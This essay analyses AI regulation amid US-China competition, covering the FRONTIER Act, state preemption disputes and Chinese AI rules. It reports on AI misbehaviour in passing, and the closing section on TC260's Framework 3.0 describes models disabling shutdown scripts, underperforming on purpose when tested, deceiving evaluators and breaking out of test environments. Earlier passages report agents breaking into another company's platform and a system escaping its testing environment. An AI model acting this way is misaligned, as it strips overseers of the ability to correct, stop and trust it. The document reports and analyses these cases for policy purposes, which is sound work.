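Most research on regulation and innovation is about pollution. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can offset some of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

Abiri relies on two reviews of the evidence on environmental rules. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in 2017 that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb pooled the results of many studies in 2018. Abiri counts 58 studies and says they confirm that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but in his footnote he describes a different finding, that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity.

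These reviews are good evidence that regulation doesn't usually cripple an industry, but weaker evidence about a race in AI. Pollution rules encourage innovation in pollution control. By analogy, AI safety rules should encourage better safety methods, which would be valuable but might not make models more capable. A delay that hardly matters to a carmaker over ten years could also matter a good deal when the lead in AI is seven months.

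Several of Abiri's other examples compare one kind of regulation with another, so they don't show whether regulation is slower than none. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut authorisation time by 40%, and firms that took part raised 15% more funding. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both cases show that a regulator with enough resources and clear deadlines can work much faster. But a 9.9-month wait for approval would still be longer than the average gap between American and Chinese AI models.

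Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth. The survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies, so it is not evidence about AI. But he also gives the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of rules that were a heavy burden. It raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

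Opponents of regulation often point to Europe. Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has imposed real costs, especially on smaller firms. But she thinks Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policies and rigid labour laws explain much more of why it trails the United States. She may well be right, but that leaves open the harder question of how many new companies and products the GDPR prevented.

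The most direct evidence about AI comes from China, which has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. Later, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. Abiri cites Baidu's delay to show that China is not a regulatory "wild west" and the faster approvals to show that oversight need not stop deployment. Together, these cases suggest that a new rule delays companies most at the start, before they and regulators have worked out what paperwork they need.

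For the largest companies, oversight costs little compared with building models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. OpenAI has estimated that a very large data centre could cost $100 billion. No start-up could afford an evaluator at Accenture's price, and the article argues that strict rules would protect companies like Anthropic from new competitors. If so, a country might keep its lead for now but lose the companies that would have extended it.

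Doing without safeguards can also cause delays. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, according to Parrack. He compares pacing to runners holding back in a long race. Pacing might slow the United States little or not at all if it prevented enough of these setbacks. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company's bad year.

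### Does speed make a country safer?

Abiri divides the security risks by when they are likely to appear, and for the near term he concentrates on disinformation. Cheap AI lets foreign governments produce fake accounts and videos in bulk. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Lawmakers could require labels that record where a file came from, make platforms disclose how they rank content, or hold them liable for foreseeable harm. AI companies have voluntarily promised labels but mostly haven't delivered them.

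For the next one to three years, he worries about models that help people make biological weapons. Governments could counter this risk by screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release. In the longer term, he fears that states racing towards AGI will deploy systems they cannot control.

Abiri is convincing about the harm a country's own models can do. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about similar activity, according to Parrack. His argument is weaker on foreign models. An intelligence service can make unlabelled fake videos with an open-weight model, and an American testing rule does not bind a developer in Beijing unless it sells in the United States. DNA screening is a better example because it works whichever model the attacker used.

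Being first can also improve a country's security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

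A lead of even a few months is therefore useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. This is a good reply to Abiri, who doubts that short leads are worth much. But it is a poor argument for deregulation, because the benefit came from withholding the model from the public while defenders used it, which a safety rule could require.

### Can a lead pay for safety?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, as long as its rival does not become more hostile. Amodei similarly wrote in September that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible, because slowing down by more than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

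Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make the United States comfortable slowing down. These people wanted tougher measures against China to create that lead, but none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. American companies have been ahead continuously since 2023, which already gives the warning some support.

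The political scientist Jeff Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants, though he allows that they might still be worthwhile. The official Chinese response to Anthropic's paper suggests that cooperation would indeed suffer.

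Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies stay ahead, but they do not show that a larger lead would make those companies more careful.

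### Does it matter who gets there first?

Ding argues more broadly that great powers gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than from inventing them first. These technologies, such as electricity, affect nearly every industry. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten of them and found that they took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons.

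China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than its AI models suggest. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", and ChinAI uses it to challenge Anthropic's fear that China, with equally good models, would put them to work faster than the United States.

Anthropic expects AI to spread much more quickly, and says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding accepts that AI might differ from earlier technologies, especially if it begins to improve itself, but thinks organisations will still need time to adapt. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a while cleaning up poor work by the AI, and an army or economy would have far more to reorganise.

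AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that the history of electricity may be a poor guide to how soon it will matter. Cyber skills could matter as soon as a model has them, because attackers can use them without waiting for the wider economy to adapt. Ding's case is stronger for productivity, since hospitals and factories have to change how people work to benefit from AI. Even Anthropic says that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

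If Ding is right, governments should worry more about rules for those who use AI than about rules for frontier developers. A three-month safety test at OpenAI would do little harm to the American economy if most firms needed years to put the model to use. A rule that made every hospital seek separate permission to use AI could do much more harm, even though it would not apply to frontier developers.

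### Which rules cost speed?

Rules that limit research itself reduce a country's lead the most. A government could cap the computing power that companies spend on developing models, or restrict the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so an American company that gave up half of its research chips would still work about 1.3 times as fast as a Chinese rival with equally capable models. Parrack notes that this advantage might not hold if China pooled its companies' chips while the United States could not, or if the export controls failed.

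Longer testing before release should shrink a country's lead less than it seems to. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies then hold each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap in underlying capability may hardly change. American companies would lose sales in the meantime. The argument fails if China can steal a model or its methods before release.

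The main kinds of rule are likely to have the following effects. The entries on reporting, fixed costs and approval for use are inferences from the evidence above, since nobody has measured these effects for frontier AI.

| Rule | What it slows | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power or automated research | Development | Uses up part of it |
| Longer testing before public release | Sales and use | Small, if developers can keep models secret |
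| Incident reports and outside evaluators | Very little at large companies | Small |
| Fixed compliance costs for every developer | New companies | Small at first, possibly larger later |
| Separate approval for each use, as in hospitals | Adoption | Little at the frontier, but lost economic gains |
| Protection against theft of models | Some development work | Could lengthen it |

A rule requiring companies to protect their models from theft is the clearest example of regulation that could help a country stay ahead. Parrack, citing a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, says that frontier companies are not on course to withstand a determined foreign government and would probably need official help. Without better security, a rival could erase a country's lead by stealing a model.

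## How has competition with China shaped American AI rules?

Since January 2025, American officials have mostly cited competition with China as a reason for fewer AI rules. President Trump and his allies argue that regulation slows American companies while Chinese ones catch up, and that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies further. The argument has worked best where the president could act alone. It has failed several times in Congress, and in 2026 some politicians began to cite the same rivalry as a reason for more oversight.

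### Repealing Biden's order

President Biden's main AI policy was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it. Biden's order required companies training very large models to report them to the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

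The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It told agencies to look for rules that held back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out some federal money. But it also asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to examine frontier models for threats to national security. Developers no longer had to report their tests, but many voluntarily continued to let the government test their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this testing began under Biden and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

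### The fight over state laws

Congress passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

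Republicans in Congress first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation through a large tax and spending bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Supporters then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

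The moratorium would have replaced most state AI laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) put it in *Congress Should Do Something*. Yet in a survey cited by Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade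 Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC said the commission had no such power.

No court had settled the matter by late November, but two states had already backed down. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The governor signed a weaker replacement in May, before any judge had ruled. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but a state may prefer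 rewriting a law to defending it against the federal government.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. CCIA welcomed the proposal and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns how quickly businesses use AI, not which country leads in frontier models.

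Erin Houchin, a Republican member of the House, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the United States should not regulate itself into "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Some consumer rules do form such a patchwork. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complains of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. But only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Bullock describes their transparency requirements as substantially identical, so a developer that complies with one has done most of what the others require. The argument about falling behind China is therefore weakest for the laws that apply to the companies competing with China at the frontier.

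Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that accounts of the American–Chinese contest overlook the division of authority between central and local governments. American states lead on AI regulation, while Washington plays a limited part. Beijing has more control, but Chinese local governments also carry out and experiment with AI policy, so the two countries have become somewhat alike. Wu attributes this to technology companies, which act as a third regulator in both countries. They get the rules they want by exploiting local protectionism and differences between local rules. As national security becomes more important, the companies gain a geopolitical role that adds to their influence.

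The preemption fight supports part of this account. xAI did get a weaker law in Colorado, though its lawsuit may not have been the reason. But when CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, he signed it. The industry's first two attempts at preemption in Congress also failed. The industry's influence seems to depend on having to persuade only a few people.

### How Mythos changed the argument

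Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, dates a "remarkable shift" in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Officials who had dismissed warnings about AI now discussed requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. The hacking risk probably persuaded them because it is a familiar threat to national security. Even an official who cares mainly about beating China can worry about a model that would help China, or anyone else, break into American power grids.

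Concern about competitiveness then delayed the policy. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says he withdrew that version amid concern that it could weaken the United States' position in AI. This is close to the influence Wu describes.

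On June 2, Trump signed a narrower order, number 14409, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In its opening section, he attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would lead the tests of hacking ability. The order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and prosecutors to give priority to crimes that involve hacking with AI. It created no licensing requirement.

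Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to stop foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to DW, the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers. It said officials were worried about a possible way to evade the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking, but that the problem was narrow and it had received no detailed written evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

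The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure Fable was aligned with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

The administration rejected compulsory review as too burdensome, then took a leading American model off the market for 18 days without a hearing. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing system and argues that, even if the decision was right, the government should not have had to improvise it from laws written for other purposes. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

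### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Two members of the House were already working on such a law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said Mythos was the reason she joined Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted preemption. Their 269-page draft of June 4, the Great American AI Act, would have required outside audits of the largest developers. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

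Trade unions objected to the exchange, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a starting point. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, because the Commerce Department could write and enforce detailed technical rules that no state could manage. But he thought its preemption was so broad that the draft was harmful overall.

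The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills. On July 23, just after an AI system escaped from its developer's testing environment, they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Houchin had warned in June about falling behind China, but now said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails were "both … necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

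The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion calculations. Ten thousand chips that each performed a quadrillion operations a second would need nearly four months to do that many. Later rounds of training count towards the total. Companies that train such models have more duties the larger they are:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
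|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the safety plan is good enough |

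A new official at the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. This may be a serious flaw, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same computing power, so a model below the threshold next year could be as dangerous as one above it today. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account, but any change to the threshold would leave fewer models covered.

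The threshold also means that most of the cost would fall on American companies. A Chinese developer that did business in the United States could be covered, but Chinese companies have much less computing power, so they are more likely to stay below the threshold.

#### Audits

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon or cyberattack, does something without human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escapes control.

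The yearly audit checks only whether a large developer follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. A licensed evaluator would check the plan itself at least every six months, including how the company uses unreleased models. The evaluator would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not define those benefits, so a company could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them.

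Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock worries that auditors hired this way may compete to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still pay their evaluators, but evaluators would have to prove their independence and could lose their licences for missing dangers. The bill would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits, which would give them one less reason to be careful.

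Bullock's other complaint about the June draft was that a company might not have to do anything about an evaluator's findings. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat stricter. A company would have 14 days to explain its planned response, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether it was adequate. But the bill leaves the rules on when a company must take corrective action to later regulations.

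#### Incidents and emergencies

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, compared with 15 days in the June draft. If someone might die or be badly hurt, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

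The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

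No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This seems to rule out a repeat of the Fable ban, but a future secretary might be able to use export law again by saying that an order was meant to keep a model out of the wrong hands abroad, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the ban, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

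### From full to floor preemption

The July bill would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but with no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. It is unclear whether the word "new" would protect existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors apparently did not mean to spare them.

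On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor" preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if a state required developers to report every serious incident within 24 hours, the July bill would block that rule because federal law would already cover incident reporting. With a floor, the state could keep the rule because 24 hours is stricter than the federal deadline of 72. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan also wants audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

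A federal floor would give up much of what the industry hoped to gain from preemption, because companies might still face stricter rules in several states, and courts might have to decide which laws were stricter. Yet the two sides are closer on frontier models than on other kinds of AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on December 1, Fiefia said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler said that Congress could create a common standard by matching the strongest state laws. That would address complaints about a patchwork of laws, but not the complaint that strict rules slow companies down.

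Trahan's position became stronger after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

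In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes, and he has so far preferred voluntary testing.

### Slowing down or stopping

The FRONTIER Act would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they managed the risks. Some people want to limit the speed of development itself. Amodei's pacing proposal would slow it, but by no more than the American lead over China.

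Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure computer systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. AI systems already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in the summer. If meeting one or two criteria were enough, the ban could apply to models that already exist.

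Other Democrats have proposed more limited measures. Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a working "kill switch", which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use after certain catastrophic incidents. A kill switch would do little to slow research, so the China argument is weaker against it.

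The argument is stronger against a pause. A pause would not bind Chinese laboratories, which are only months behind. Even the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its first regulations. A pause that lasted until Congress had created and staffed a new agency could easily use up the American lead.

Supporters of a pause can reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they rely partly on copying American models. This is a good reply for a pause of a few months, but over several years those companies would have time to do more of the research themselves. Supporters can also argue that Beijing does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it saw a chance to overtake the United States.

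Their best reply is that the United States gains nothing by building a superintelligence before China does if nobody can control it. Amodei's approach accounts for that danger without assuming that China will stop, but a pause longer than the American lead would probably need a matching commitment from Beijing.

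## How does China regulate AI while trying to catch up?

China requires more than the United States does of companies that release chatbots. A company must register its algorithm, test its model for forbidden content and let officials try it themselves. Most of this work concerns what the model may say, and officials have only recently paid much attention to capabilities such as breaking into other computers. The government has softened several rules while Chinese companies try to catch up with American ones.

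### What a company must do to release a model

The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access through an API, which lets other firms build the model into their own products. Universities and companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

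A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its AI service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The wording of this condition comes from older internet rules and is broad enough to cover most popular chatbots.

A national standard in force since November 2025 describes what a company should check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Before a company collects training data from a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the site. It must sample again after collecting the data.

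The company must also sample the model's answers, and at least 90% of them must be free of 31 types of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions but answer all others. Without the requirement to answer, a developer could pass the test by making its model refuse anything that sounded political.

The company then submits its results to the CAC. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the company also gives officials accounts and API access so they can run their own tests. Officials have not usually asked for the model's weights, which would let them run it independently.

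After launch, the company is responsible for what its model generates. If it discovers illegal content, it must remove the content, retrain the model and inform the authorities. It must also report and act against users who break the law. It has to label AI-generated images and video, and social media platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now show users these labels. Officials can make the company explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithm works. They can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a serious problem.

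These powers let officials examine how a company trained a model, even though the rules apply only once the model is offered to the public. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the powers don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a model during development, access of the kind Amodei has proposed for American laboratories.

### How the rules softened in 2023

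The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text, published in July, was noticeably gentler:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and public services | Public services only |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
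| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take steps to make output more accurate |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure its accuracy and diversity | Companies must take steps to improve both |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such requirement |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain it, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
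| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change in scope between the draft and the July text may be smaller than it looks. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translate the draft as covering research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence could also mean only research and development for public services. The July text removed the ambiguity by exempting all other research and development.

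Other changes made the rules possible to obey. The draft required a language model's output to be true, which no company could guarantee, so it would have made every chatbot in China illegal or left officials to decide whom to punish. The fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) was small, and officials kept the much more serious power to suspend a service. The rule on illegal output became stricter in one respect, because it added a requirement that companies report such output.

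Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version. They included the economic planning agency and the ministries responsible for science and industry, whose job is partly to help Chinese technology companies grow. The July text also added a promise to give development and security equal weight. These agencies probably argued for gentler rules, though they have not published their discussions.

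### Is China lenient in order to compete?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the best-known account of why the rules are gentle. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that these laws offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. She calls this approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But she warns that regulation may fall behind the technology until a serious accident happens.

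The changes between April and July 2023 support her argument. The way officials write the technical rules also supports it, though less strongly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, which they all have to follow. But companies help write technical standards in most countries, so their involvement isn't strong evidence of special treatment.

Her argument has several problems. Baidu was not the only company to hold back a model in 2023. Sheehan says companies waited three to six months for the new rules and the first approvals, which were effectively licences but have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on the tests and paperwork. Delaying Chinese companies just after ChatGPT's release is hard to reconcile with an aim of helping them catch up quickly.

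It is also unclear whom the leniency gives Chinese companies an advantage over. American companies did not have to file a model with the federal government before release, so even the softened Chinese rules were stricter. An advantage over European companies is more plausible. Chinese rules also protect domestic companies from foreign competition at home, because the CAC can have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese law.

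Zhang could fairly reply that policy moved toward leniency, since regulators chose to lift the much heavier burden that the April draft would have imposed. But they were lenient selectively. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, where Beijing has given up very little. The rules are much looser on hacking and other dangerous capabilities. Competition alone doesn't explain why the government kept the expensive rules and left out tests that might have cost companies less.

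### New rules for companions and agents

China still has no general AI law. By April 2026, three groups of legal scholars had proposed one, but articles in state media said that conditions were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The government has instead added rules for particular uses.

In October 2025, China's national legislature also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, a change covered in *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The article, in force since January 2026, promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, along with better ethics rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it creates no detailed duties for developers. The amendments also raised some fines, which matters because the Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law for many of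 their penalties.

The rules on AI companions are more specific. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares them with a draft from December 2025. The draft covered all human-like AI, while the final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required companies to have a person take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. Companies now have to offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact, which is cheaper to do for millions of users.

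Regulators strengthened the protections for children. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that Chinese AI rules do little for the public, though she wrote before these rules existed. As in 2023, regulators dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet, but this time they also added restrictions that will lose some companies customers.

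Companies that do AI research must now also set up ethics committees to review projects before they begin, under measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on April 2. An earlier draft required the committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception.

Regulators have moved more cautiously on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that under the agencies' policy, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a guide to using agents safely in July and a draft guide for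 developers in September. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

TC260 has become central to how China makes AI rules. It works under the CAC's guidance, and its members come from companies, universities and state institutes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the committee to keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding regulations. The CAC can then update its advice every year, whereas a law would take much longer and could leave companies stuck with its mistakes.

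In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called on it to anticipate frontier risks.

### Framework 3.0

On September 14, 2026, the committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version of its main guidance. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people might not be able to predict or control where this leads. The listed risks include models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse instructions or gain unauthorized computer access.

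The framework also describes recent cases in which models altered or disabled the script that would have shut them down. In other cases, models deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The framework does not name the developers, but the last case closely resembles the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer.

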